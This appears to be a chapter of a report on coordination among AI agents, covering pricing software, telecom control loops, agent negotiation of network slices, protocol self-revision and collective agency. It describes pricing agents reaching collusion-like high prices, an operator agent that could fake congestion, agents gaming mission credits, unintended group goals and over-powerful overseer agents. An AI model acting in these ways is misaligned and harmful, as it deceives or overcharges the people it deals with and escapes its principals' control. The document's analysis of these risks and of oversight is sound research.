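Shared pricing software is easier to challenge under existing law, because the firms' dealings with a common supplier can be evidence of an agreement. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and RealPage could train its models on that data only if it was at least 12 months old.

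Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for this approach. The rule would have less effect in online markets, where competitors' prices are public, and Bichler and colleagues' agent followed its rival to high prices without seeing the rival's prices.

Some US states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and pressuring another firm to adopt such an algorithm's recommended price. The conspiracy requirement means the first prohibition would not obviously apply to two shops that each bought access to the same language model and asked it to maximise profit.

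## Network controllers and negotiated network services

The programs that control a telecom network affect each other through shared equipment, rather than through customers as pricing agents do. They can work against each other even when a single company owns them all.

Such a program often runs in a closed control loop, in which it measures the state of the network, decides whether to change anything, acts, and measures again to see the effect. For example, a program might read the traffic on a mobile mast every minute. If traffic is above 80% of capacity, the program switches on another carrier (a frequency band on which the mast exchanges data with phones), and the next reading shows whether that was enough.

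Engineers wrote this rule and chose the 80%. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards loops in which a trained model makes the decision. Operators can also give the software an intent, which states the result they want but not how to achieve it. This moves control from the strategy level to the objective level. Some loops in the survey take between 10 milliseconds and one second, which is too fast for a person to approve each step.

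### Selling a reserved share of the network

Operators also use control loops to sell more reliable service. With network slicing, an operator runs several virtual networks on the same physical equipment and gives each its own targets for speed, delay and reliability.

RCR Wireless News' *Negotiating network slices with AI* gives the example of a factory that wants two hours of service for its driverless vehicles at 50 megabits per second, with a delay of one millisecond. The operator reserves capacity for the vehicles' slice, monitors the delay, and moves resources if the network gets busy. A service-level agreement specifies the promised performance and often entitles the customer to a refund if the operator falls short.

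### A proposal to renegotiate during service

Today, a person usually has to submit the customer's request through a form on the operator's portal, and the order then takes days or weeks to pass through the operator's business and technical systems. *Dynamic Network-as-a-Service Life-Cycle Automation Using End-to-End Agent Negotiation* (Janz, Rahimi and Yu, 2026) proposes that agents for the customer and the operator take over this step. The agents would agree on terms in seconds and keep negotiating for as long as the service runs.

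All three work for Huawei, which makes network equipment. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is a proposal, not a standard, and it reports no tests. It expires on 10 December 2026 unless they update it.

An order would go through four steps:

1. The customer's software turns the needs of its applications into a request for bandwidth, delay and availability. It attaches a "wallet", a signed authorisation that limits how much the agent may spend, for what kind of work and until when.
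2. The operator's software checks the wallet, looks up how scarce the requested capacity is, and returns a quote.
3. The customer's agent accepts, refuses or makes a counter-offer. When it accepts, it deducts the price from a running total, so that a reissued agreement can't spend the same money twice.
4. The operator's agent signs the agreement. Other agents set up the service and monitor it.

The messages would travel over a protocol such as Agent2Agent, and the wallet resembles the mandates in AP2. A language model can make judgements such as whether to accept a counter-offer, but ordinary code checks every payment and blocks any offer below the customer's minimum service level. If the model is unavailable, the system uses fixed rules for every decision.

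The operator would raise the price of a route as its forecast use grows, and stop selling it when it is nearly full. Suppose a trading firm pays 100 an hour to send its orders over a short route between two exchanges. Another customer's traffic begins to fill the route, and the operator forecasts that the firm's orders will soon arrive too late. The operator's agent offers a different route with the same delay for 180 an hour. This is within the firm's wallet limit of 250, so its agent accepts, and the operator moves the traffic without interrupting it. When the congestion clears, the operator's agent offers the original terms again. For a data transfer that can tolerate some delay, the two agents might agree on a longer route for 60.

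Janz and colleagues describe a similar episode, without prices, as a benefit of the scheme, but the scheme also shifts a risk to the customer. Under an ordinary service-level agreement, the operator must meet the promised delay or compensate the customer, even if someone else caused the congestion. In this example, the firm pays 80 an hour more to keep the delay it had already paid for.

The wallet could also weaken the customer's bargaining position. It travels with the request, so an operator's agent that can read the limit of 250 has little reason to quote only 180. A wallet that proved only that the customer could afford a particular quote would avoid this.

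The customer can't check the operator's side either, because the scheme deliberately hides how the operator allocates capacity. An operator could exaggerate congestion to charge more. Janz and colleagues list as an open question how to design prices that give the right incentives without revealing this information.

They also say that no human would be involved in renegotiation, but their security section recommends human review of decisions with significant operational consequences, which could easily include moving a live trading connection.

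### What operators have deployed

Some operators sell slicing commercially, but it isn't common yet. It normally requires a "standalone" 5G network, which doesn't rely on a 4G core. About 390 operators sell 5G, but Baburajan (2026), in *Ericsson Mobility Report*, puts the number with standalone networks at nearly 100. Ericsson, which sells network equipment, most recently counted 106 slicing offerings from 46 operators, up from 65 offerings a year earlier, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*. Six operators accounted for half of those 65 (Ericsson, 2025).

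Operators can sell a network slice without agents, and many could not yet automate the process. Ericsson's *Differentiated connectivity entering the market at speed* (2026) found in June that most had not updated the systems they would need for setting up, monitoring and guaranteeing such services at scale.

Some operators are testing agents to manage the network services they sell. Nokia (2026) announced in February that du, an operator in the United Arab Emirates, and Orange were piloting agents that adjust slices on live networks. These agents combine network measurements with public information about events, road traffic and weather, so they could give payment terminals at a stadium more capacity before a concert. Computer Weekly's *Blue Planet, Telefónica unveil AI-powered 5G slicing design proof of concept* (2026) reported that Telefónica's German company has tried agents that help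 design slices. Blackman (2026), in *Where the agentic world kicks in*, describes Verizon's move from scripted automation to agents that work across several parts of its network, while the company keeps control of the goals and guardrails.

None of these projects appears to include a customer's agent that negotiates with the operator's agent. RCR Wireless News calls automated sales of slices between businesses "still largely aspirational" and notes that even commercial deployments, such as Singtel's slices for major events, involve a fair amount of manual setup. It is also unclear who would be liable if two agents arranged a slice for a factory's vehicles and the slice failed while the vehicles were moving.

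### Two sound decisions and an overloaded mast

An operator can have coordination problems even before a customer's agent is involved. Belter and Głąbowski describe a network in which one controller switches off equipment to save energy while another adds capacity for expected traffic. They give no figures, so suppose a mast near a stadium has three carriers, X, Y and Z, which can each handle 400 megabits per second. X and Y are on, and Z is off. Both controllers plan every 15 minutes and are set to keep traffic at or below 80% of capacity.

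At 9:50 pm, traffic is 300. The energy controller calculates that Y can handle this alone, so it switches off X. This is a good decision if traffic stays at or below 320 and no other controller needs X.

The capacity controller also makes its plan at 9:50. A match ends at 10 pm, and the controller correctly forecasts that traffic will rise to 900. X and Y can't handle that, so it switches on Z. This is a good decision if X and Y stay on.

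| | Carriers on | Capacity | Traffic | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy controller's plan | Y | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Capacity controller's plan | X, Y and Z | 1,200 | 900 | 75% |
| Result at 10 pm | Y and Z | 800 | 900 | 113% |

The mast can't carry a ninth of the traffic until the controllers run again at 10:05. It also saves no energy compared with 9:49, because two carriers are still on.

Making either controller more intelligent would not necessarily help. The capacity controller's forecast was exactly right, and the energy controller would have passed any test in which it ran alone. Running the control loops more often could make things worse. If both controllers ran every minute, the energy controller might spend the last ten minutes of the match switching off carriers that the capacity controller had just switched on. Belter and Głąbowski warn of such cycles, in which controllers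 keep correcting each other.

The risk is greater when the controllers come from different suppliers. O-RAN, a set of specifications for radio networks with open interfaces, lets an operator install control programs from several companies on the same network. Belter and Głąbowski cite research showing that these programs can conflict and reduce performance. Existing remedies mostly use fixed rules, which may block some actions or undo a change after performance has already dropped.

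### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can use an assume-guarantee contract to state what a controller relies on. The contract consists of an assumption A about the controller's environment and a guarantee G about what the controller will achieve. The controller has to ensure G only when the environment satisfies A.

The energy controller's assumption (A) is that traffic stays at or below 320 and that no other controller needs X. The capacity controller's assumption is that X and Y stay on and that traffic doesn't exceed the forecast. Both contracts guarantee (G) that traffic uses at most 80% of the mast's capacity. At 10 pm the mast is overloaded, but neither controller has broken its contract, because both assumptions are false.

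Writing the contracts down makes it possible to check whether the controllers fit together. Two contracts compose when one component's guarantee supplies what the other assumes. Suppose a forecasting program has this contract:

- A₁: its traffic readings are less than a minute old
- G₁: real traffic will be at most 10% above the forecast

The capacity controller relies on the forecast:

- A₂: real traffic will be at most 10% above the forecast, and carriers that the controller wants on stay on
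- G₂: real traffic will be at most 88% of capacity

The controller achieves G₂ by switching on enough carriers to keep the forecast at or below 80% of capacity, since 1.1 × 80% = 88%. This works for forecasts up to 960, which is 80% of the capacity of all three carriers. G₁ satisfies the first half of A₂, so an engineer can combine the contracts to conclude that if the readings are recent and the carriers stay on, actual traffic will be at most 88% of capacity. The engineer doesn't need to know how the forecasting program works, and the program's supplier can replace its model as long as the new one meets the contract.

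The combined contract still assumes that the carriers stay on, because nothing in the forecaster's contract covers that. The energy controller violated this assumption. The operator could prevent this by requiring the energy controller to guarantee that every carrier the capacity controller requests stays on. With that guarantee, X would have been on at 10 pm.

### When each contract depends on the other

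Composition can fail when two components each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose a separate controller manages the cable link between the mast and the rest of the network. The radio controller guarantees that X stays on if the link runs at full speed, since extra radio capacity is useless if the link can't carry the data. The link controller guarantees that the link runs at full speed if X is on.

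The two contracts allow X to be on with the link at full speed, but they don't guarantee it. Both also hold when X is off and the link is slow, because neither assumption is then true. After a power cut, the mast could stay in that state indefinitely while both controllers complied with their contracts. Logically, "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" establish only that P and Q are both true or both false.

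Engineers can repair the argument by adding a starting point and an order in time. The radio controller could guarantee that X will be on in the next minute if the link has run at full speed in every minute so far. The link controller could guarantee that the link will run at full speed in the next minute if X has been on in every minute so far. If X is on and the link runs at full speed in the first minute, both guarantees apply to the second minute, then to the third, and so on.

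A single interruption breaks this chain. Once the link has been slow for a minute, the radio controller's assumption is false, and the controller no longer has to keep X on. The operator therefore needs a restart procedure that restores the link's speed, turns X back on and begins the count again.

### Checking assumptions while the network runs

A proof that contracts compose doesn't guarantee that their remaining assumptions hold while the network is running. A runtime check compares A with the actual state of the network and triggers a response when A no longer holds or soon won't. In the stadium example, software could compare the energy controller's limit of 320 with the capacity controller's forecast of 900, leaving ten minutes to switch X back on. A check of current traffic alone would show 300 and raise no alarm until the crowd was already leaving.

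The check adds a warning and a chance to act, but it doesn't make A true, so the operator also needs a fallback that works without A. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. For the mast, the simpler controller could keep all three carriers on. That would waste electricity on quiet nights but would not require a forecast. The fallback would still fail if traffic exceeded 1,200 or a carrier broke down, so it also relies on assumptions, though fewer of them.

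Belter and Głąbowski propose an assurance layer that would do this for many controllers at once. It would store each decision with its assumptions and the equipment it depends on, and recheck the decision when any of these changed. When two decisions conflicted, the layer could modify, delay or reject one, or reverse an action a controller had already taken. In their example, service has priority over energy saving, so the layer reduces a carrier's power instead of letting the energy controller switch it off.

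The checks have to be fast enough for the loop they protect. If a loop has 100 milliseconds, and the controller needs 60 to decide and 15 to apply the change, 25 are left for the check. Comparing every pair among N controllers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 controllers that is 190 comparisons, which would take 190 milliseconds at one millisecond each. Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only controllers that share equipment and doing slower analysis in the background. They have not yet measured how well this works.

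### What the survey finds missing

Operators already have many of the parts. Some can test a change in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The twin can predict what will happen if the energy controller switches off X, but Belter and Głąbowski point out that this doesn't show whether the controller should be allowed to do it under current conditions. Researchers working on trustworthy AI mostly examine one model at a time. The Simplex idea has been extended to groups of autonomous machines, but a telecom network combines controllers with different designs, objectives and speeds.

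The survey finds no general mechanism that records what each controller's decision depends on, detects when a change has invalidated an earlier approval, and coordinates the response. An operator could build one fairly easily for the two controllers on the mast, because their rules are explicit. For example, the limit of 320 follows directly from the 80% target. A neural network that had learned when to switch off carriers would not have an explicit limit like this.

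Belter and Głąbowski suggest reconstructing the assumptions behind a model's decision from the operator's policies, the state of the network at the time, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and a record of the conditions in which similar decisions worked. They accept that the resulting list may be incomplete. Where information is missing, the assurance layer would at first treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stayed the same. This is cautious, but traffic on a mast changes constantly, so the layer could recheck or block a large share of useful decisions.

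The layer also needs a rule for which controller takes priority when they conflict. A single operator can rank service above energy saving, but Belter and Głąbowski see no settled way to rank two equally critical controllers. A trading firm and its network operator have no shared manager to set priorities, and the firm can't check the operator's assumptions about congestion without data that the operator keeps private.

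## Whether the services go beyond the problems people set

In the telecom proposal, a customer decides how much its agent may spend and how poor a connection it may accept, and the agents settle the rest. The seven cases divide the decisions between people and software in different ways:

| Case | What people fixed | What the software chose | Level of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Messages, bidding procedure, pricing formula, scoring rule | The figures in each bid, and the winner under the scoring rule | Strategy |
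| Supply contracts | Turns, ten-round limit, the two terms to settle, profit as the goal | Offers, messages, when to accept | Protocol |
| Project Deal | Budget, each person's wishes and price limits | Trading partners, prices, how to run a sale | Close to objective |
| Auctions and matching | All the rules, each trader's values or preferences | Bids, asking prices, rankings | Protocol |
| Beer supply chain | Who orders from whom, weekly cycle, costs to minimise | The size of each order | Protocol |
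| Pricing | Products, customers' demand, profit as the goal | The price in each period | Protocol |
| Telecom networks | Load targets and switching rules, or spending and service limits in the negotiation proposal | Which equipment to run, or which terms to accept | Strategy, or protocol in the proposal |

Most rows describe experiments, and firms often leave less open. Walmart's chatbot, for instance, bargained only over trade-offs that staff had defined.

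An experiment's design also limits what it can show. An agent in the Beer Game replies with one number a week, so it could not have proposed a shared warehouse however capable it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes studies of how well agents with assigned roles and protocols perform a task as a team from studies of what larger structure emerges when agents meet in an open-ended environment. Of the seven cases, only Project Deal comes close to an open-ended environment.

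### Four meanings of "going beyond"

Suppose a supermarket chain tells its agent to buy 500 cases of frozen raspberries as cheaply as possible, with five offers allowed on each side. The agent could go beyond what the chain had in mind in four ways:

- It finds an unforeseen strategy. It notices that the processor's agent always gives in at the end, so it makes four useless offers before a serious one.
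- It adds a new issue to the deal. The chain's trucks drive home empty past the processor's warehouse, so the agent offers to collect the goods. If this costs the chain 2 a case and saves the processor 6, the surplus rises from 40 to 44.
- It changes the protocol, for instance by dropping the exchange of offers and inviting several processors to an auction.
- It adopts a new objective, such as keeping this processor in business. It then pays more than it has to, although nobody asked for this and the chain gains nothing.

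Only the last of these changes the agent's goal. The others can still do harm, since an unforeseen strategy can cost outsiders a lot of money.

The cases contain good evidence of unforeseen strategies. The clearest example is tacit price coordination, in which agents reached high prices that nobody had told them to charge. However, they had been told to seek profit, and high prices were profitable.

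There is much less evidence of agents raising new issues, partly because most of the experiments didn't allow it. Liang and Xu's agents could agree only on a quantity and a payment. In Project Deal, two agents arranged a day out with a dog in a market meant for belongings, but the dog's owner may have suggested this in her interview, in which case her agent only worked out the details.

The ruby auction also came from Project Deal, where the agents filled a gap in the rules. That is easier than replacing a rule people have written.

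### A protocol that its own agents revised

In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (February 2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz deliberately had agents redesign a protocol. Both work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, where several models may have to agree on decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

The test used six designs for Byzantine consensus, which lets a group of computers agree even if some are faulty or malicious. Six agents judged the designs. Three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, both far behind the best models of late 2026. Each agent specialised in a different criterion, such as the completeness of the proofs, simplicity or the amount of computing required.

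All six designs had already passed four fixed requirements. They had to work as long as fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, and the number of messages could grow no faster than the square of the number of computers. They also needed complete arguments for their correctness and an explanation of at most 500 words. The agents could not relax any of this. What varied was the rule for turning six opinions into a decision:

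| Rule | Designs accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Every agent must approve | 0 |
| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 |
| First protocol designed by the agents | 2 |
| The agents' revised protocol | 3 |

Under the first rule, every design drew an objection from at least one specialist agent. Averaging the agents' ratings ended the deadlock, but high ratings from the others could then outweigh one agent's serious objection.

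The researchers then asked the agents for a protocol that would accept more designs than unanimity did, without reducing everything to one score. The agents' protocol first drops any design that another one beats, meaning that the other scores at least as well with every agent and better with at least one. It then calculates each agent's regret:

regret = the agent's highest score for any design − its score for this design

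A design fails if any agent's regret exceeds a limit. The remaining designs go through a fixed number of rounds, each requiring less support than the last. An objection counts only if it names a technical fault that others can check, and a design can't pass until the agents have resolved every such objection.

For the revision, the agents could propose changes to the regret limit, the support required in each round and the handling of ties, but the five-part structure stayed in place. A change needed approval from four agents and had to pass checks that the protocol would still end in finite time and keep its records. The old version also had to remain available. Five of the six agents approved the new settings, and one more design passed.

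An extra acceptance doesn't necessarily mean a better design. Suppose the cost specialist scores its favourite design 0.9 and another 0.5, a regret of 0.4. The second design fails under a regret limit of 0.3 but can pass unchanged under a limit of 0.5. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge this and treat the number of acceptances as a measure of how well a rule resolves disagreement, not of the designs' quality.

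The researchers call the study exploratory because they ran each rule once, on one set of designs, and made one revision. Further revisions might have helped, gone in circles or made things worse. Nobody tried to manipulate the process, and the researchers checked the fixed constraints by inspecting records rather than by proof. The study shows that agents can design a protocol and then adjust it within limits. But the goal of accepting more designs came from the researchers, so it is not an example of agents adopting a new objective.

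### Broad capability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that agents that can rewrite their own rules need not become one large agent with plans of its own, even if they are far more capable than people. At the time, many discussions of advanced AI assumed a single system pursuing one broad goal. Drexler proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing circuits, or developing new services when someone needs them. Together they could do almost anything, although no single service would need an aim beyond its current job.

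A translation program can draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still have no goal beyond the next translation, because a system's intelligence doesn't determine how broad its goals are. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough to fit some utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. This is a weak condition. A program that acts only once meets it automatically, because it makes no other choice that could conflict with the first.

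A group of rational services need not have a utility function at all. Suppose three services choose a carrier for the raspberries by majority vote:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores can match all three results, so the group's preferences are inconsistent even though each service's own preferences are consistent.

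Drexler adds that services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, which is useful to a client. For example, a supermarket chain that distrusts one forecasting service can ask a rival service. Treating the two services as a single agent would leave out that option.

This reasoning shows that a group of services need not behave like one agent, but it can't rule out that some groups will. Drexler accepts this limit and warns that linked services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He calls for research on how to avoid it.

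### Why services might merge or receive wider goals

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees that services may replace people in most demanding jobs before any single system can do everything, but he doubts that people can keep dividing difficult work into separate, understandable tasks after that. Writing an essay about a complicated idea, for instance, requires keeping the whole idea in mind. If many services need the same abilities, it may also take less work to build those abilities once, in one system.

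Another objection is that the service combining the others would need broad knowledge and would have to follow plans over a long time to handle any new job. If it also had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Drexler could reply that this overseer can itself consist of bounded services. Ngo expects that reply and thinks the real dispute is whether such a system could compete with a more unified one.

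Competition might also lead firms to remove the people who direct AI services. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, a firm has little reason to keep the executive. The firm may then combine its services under a broad goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler also considers this dangerous, and more relevant than other threats. But Drexler argues in his report that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

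The experiments in the seven cases partly support each view. One general model, GPT-5-mini, negotiated supply contracts, bid in auctions, ordered beer and set prices. This is closer to Ngo's expectation that shared abilities would end up in one system than to a picture of many specialised components. But each copy had a narrow task and no goal of helping the others, much as Drexler proposed.

The argument about competition is harder to test with these cases, because researchers, not rival firms, chose most of the goals. Firms will plausibly prefer agents that need fewer instructions. But if a firm replaces "buy 500 cases below 80" with "maximise profit", people have still set the objective, though a wider one that leaves the agent more room for strategies they would dislike.

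### When a group acts like one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the risk that simple AI systems unintentionally form a larger agent. Drexler had described this risk, as had Hammond and colleagues (2025), who treat new capabilities and new goals separately. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Likewise, one program that plans experiments, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that makes chemicals might together design a dangerous compound.

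A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. In a hypothetical example, each moderation program on a social network tries only to raise engagement or remove unwanted posts, but together they steadily push users' political views in one direction. The 2025 account treats it as reasonable to speak of a goal when doing so helps predict behaviour. It calls the subject speculative and reports no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

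*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports experiments showing that coordination among language models can create a bias that the individual models lack, or overturn one that they have. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure whether members of a group complement each other, and says that more work is needed to establish when they do. Neither result requires the group to have a goal. Ten buying agents could all settle on the same carrier because each wants to match the rest, without anyone, or the group, wanting that carrier in particular.

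Jørgensen and colleagues propose a stricter test. A group counts as one agent if treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its members or surroundings.

They illustrate this with a common design for learning programs. One part, the actor, chooses actions that the other part, the critic, rates highly. The critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Suppose such a program sets the price of raspberries and its reward is profit. Neither part seeks profit, but if customers begin to prefer cheaper fruit, the critic's predictions change and the actor lowers the price. One could predict this change by assuming that the system as a whole seeks profit, and the researchers prove a version of this for a single decision.

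The definition has to exclude empty goals. A stone behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent to everything, but describing it that way doesn't help predict anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require an agent's policy to change in at least some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be an agent in this sense if every member keeps the same decision rule however the others' rules change. This supports Drexler's point that a fixed function can't adapt to serve another agent's purpose. The result is less reassuring about language models, which readily change their approach when their instructions or opponents change.

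The protocol can also determine whether a group behaves like one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much pollution their country should produce. The researchers changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. They compared their errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change.

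| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, a country behaved almost like a single agent. When a random citizen decided, describing the country that way was worse than useless. Whether the same people look like one agent can therefore depend on how they combine their choices. The simulated citizens were simple formulas, and Jørgensen and colleagues only suggest applying the test to language models.

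### What would count as a new objective

Researchers can use the same idea to look for an objective that nobody set. The supposed new objective and the agent's instructions have to predict different behaviour, and the objective has to predict what the agent actually does better than the instructions do.

High prices alone don't meet this standard. Suppose two pricing agents, told to maximise profit, both charge a high price and earn 10 a week each. Researchers could change the market so that the high price earns 3 and the low price earns 8, whatever the rival charges, and tell both agents about the change. An agent that is pursuing profit will switch to the low price. One that keeps the high price might be pursuing high prices for their own sake, but it might also have misread the message or be following a habit.

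The evidence would be more convincing if the agent could state correctly that the high price was losing money and still tried to keep prices high by other means. If software capped its price, for example, it might hold back stock so that its rival could charge more. Researchers would also have to show that nothing in the prompt called for this behavior.

Of the seven cases, the preference for even splits is the best candidate for an aim that people did not set. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the firms wanted profit, but all nine models moved the split towards the middle, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about fairness. This could be a sensible tactic for an agent that is unsure what the other side will accept, or a failure to work out how much patience is worth. A researcher could tell the agent that the other side will accept a more profitable offer and see whether it still asks for less. If so, the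 agent would have an aim that its client had not set. That aim would probably come from the model's training, so it would not show that coordination between services creates new objectives.

Showing that a group of agents had acquired a goal of its own would take a different experiment. Suppose four ordering agents are each told to cut their own company's costs, and they build up a shared reserve of beer. Researchers could remove the reserve, replace the agents one at a time with other models, and make the reserve expensive for every company. If the agents kept rebuilding it at a loss to every company, a group goal would explain their behaviour better than their four individual goals. None of the seven cases contains anything like this.

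An AI system can be inventive in research while working on a problem someone else set. By late 2026, AI models could choose research experiments well and had solved open mathematical problems, but people had supplied the tasks and the problems.

Someone who thinks that AI services only optimise can cite all of this as evidence. People set every objective in the table, and even the surprising behaviour, such as finding a brilliant proof or an unusually profitable price, makes sense as a way of pursuing those objectives.

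The opposing case is that services can go beyond the problems people set while still pursuing the objectives people gave them. The pricing agents found a way for competitors to keep prices high without an agreement, although nobody had set them that problem. An agent given only an objective also has to decide whom to deal with, what to bargain over and under which rules. People used to define these problems, and getting one wrong can be expensive. The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree, because one uses "the problem" to mean the final aim and the other includes the problems an agent sets itself along the way.

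### Steering markets of agents

People who leave these intermediate decisions to agents can still shape the market in which the agents act. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses several ways to do this. The proposals are conceptual, and the researchers have not tested them as a system.

The researchers describe a market of agents as a sandbox that may be more or less separate from the human economy. At one extreme, agents take part in the human economy, and a crash among them harms everyone. The researchers expect this arrangement by default, because no single firm or government controls how much passes between the two economies. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the US stock market in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

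A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of a crisis, especially if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. But a supermarket chain couldn't use a fully sealed market, because its agent has to buy real raspberries. Sealed markets are more useful for tests. Bansal and colleagues recommend running simulations like theirs before deployment, and researchers could also replace agents one by one in these simulations and look for group goals.

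Another proposal is to give every user the same budget and then auction shared resources, such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 100 credits. Ada's agent buys computing time for 60, and Ben's buys access to a dataset for 90. At these prices, Ada could have bought the dataset and kept 10 credits, so she has no reason to envy Ben.

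Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better, and that people without agents would be left out. Project Deal suggests the first problem is real, since people with the weaker model got worse prices there even though everyone had the same budget.

A "mission economy" would go further and set an objective for the whole market. For example, a city could pay credits for each delivery by electric truck, and agents would look for ways to earn them. They might also split one delivery into ten to collect more credits. Even if agents don't exploit the rules, a mission can lead the market to neglect other goals or favour solutions that officials already had in mind. Tomašev and colleagues hope that agents will be easier to coordinate than people because programmers can write the incentives into the market directly.

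Giving many services one shared mission would deliberately make a market behave more like a single agent. Drexler's approach keeps tasks bounded partly to avoid that. A mission could be worth the risk if its aim is narrow and easy to measure, but a badly chosen one would misdirect all the services at once.

Agents could also carry credentials. A marketplace might sign a digital statement that a processor's agent had completed 500 deliveries, and the supermarket's agent could verify the signature. The statement is only as reliable as the marketplace that signed it. Regulators could revoke credentials or ban deals with unregistered agents. To stop one person from using invented identities to claim many budgets, a market could require proof that each account belongs to a different human being, though some versions rely on iris scans.

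Agents trade too fast for people to watch every deal, so Tomašev and colleagues expect other AI agents to do much of the monitoring. They stress that these overseers would need support from laws and institutions. Ngo's worry about an overseer service applies here, since an agent that can suspend any other agent in the market has more power than the traders it supervises. A narrower design would let the overseer halt and report a transaction, while a person decided whether to exclude the trading agent.

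## Why the assumptions are hard to check or guarantee

Agents in all seven cases relied on modelling assumptions, and many of their failures began with a false one. The assumptions concerned four things:

- the principal's wishes, as when an agent bought a man the snowboard he already owned
- the other agents, as when an energy controller switched off a carrier that another controller needed
- the environment, as when a check on a supply contract relied on a demand forecast
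- the reliability of messages and software, as when a game recorded a crashed call as an order of zero

A firm can check some of these assumptions fairly directly by asking the principal, comparing its demand forecasts with sales, and logging failed calls separately. Assumptions about other agents are harder to check, because those agents also form expectations and may change their behaviour when the firm's agent changes its own.

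### Predicting an agent that is predicting you

Suppose the supermarket chain's agent is trying to predict the lowest price that the processor's agent will accept. That price depends on how much the processor's agent expects the chain to pay, which depends on what it thinks the chain's agent expects, and so on without end. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, treat this regress as a central problem for agents that learn alongside other agents. They also note that standard reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever worked before, assumes that the environment stays the same. That assumption fails if the processor's agent is learning too, because that agent has changed since last month's negotiations.

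An equilibrium would end the regress, because each agent's prediction would then be correct. But agents whose first predictions are wrong still have to reach one, and a game called matching pennies shows why that can be difficult.

Ada and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. If the pennies match, Ben pays Ada a euro, and otherwise she pays him one. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, since an opponent who notices any habit can exploit it. A buyer's agent that can inspect deliveries and a seller's agent that can send less than was ordered are in a similar position, because the buyer wants to inspect exactly when the seller cheats, and the seller wants to cheat exactly when the buyer doesn't inspect.

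### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players can learn to play an equilibrium if they start with suitable beliefs. The players repeat the same game indefinitely, and each knows their own payoffs. Each initially assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies, updates them after every round with Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. If both players' initial beliefs allow for the strategy the other actually uses, their predictions become accurate in the long run and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

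Economists call this condition a grain of truth, and the starting probability can be small. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 99% chance that Ben tosses a fair coin every round and a 1% chance that he always plays heads. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so after seeing ten heads, she gives "always heads" a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 91%. If she had started at 0%, she would still be at 0% after a thousand heads.

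*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that meets the condition. The set also fits the two raspberry processors that compete on price. Each processor expects the other to charge the high price until some unknown week, or until somebody undercuts, and then to charge the low price from then on. The best reply is to charge the high price until a cut by the rival seems likely enough, then switch to the low price. That reply belongs to the same set, so each processor's beliefs allow for what the other does.

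However, one addition to the set can void the guarantee. If each processor also considers it possible that the other copies its rival's last price, the best reply falls outside the enlarged set.

### Why varied beliefs are not enough

Keeping an open mind about what the opponent might do does not guarantee that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, if both players hold suitably varied beliefs and choose the best strategy given those beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

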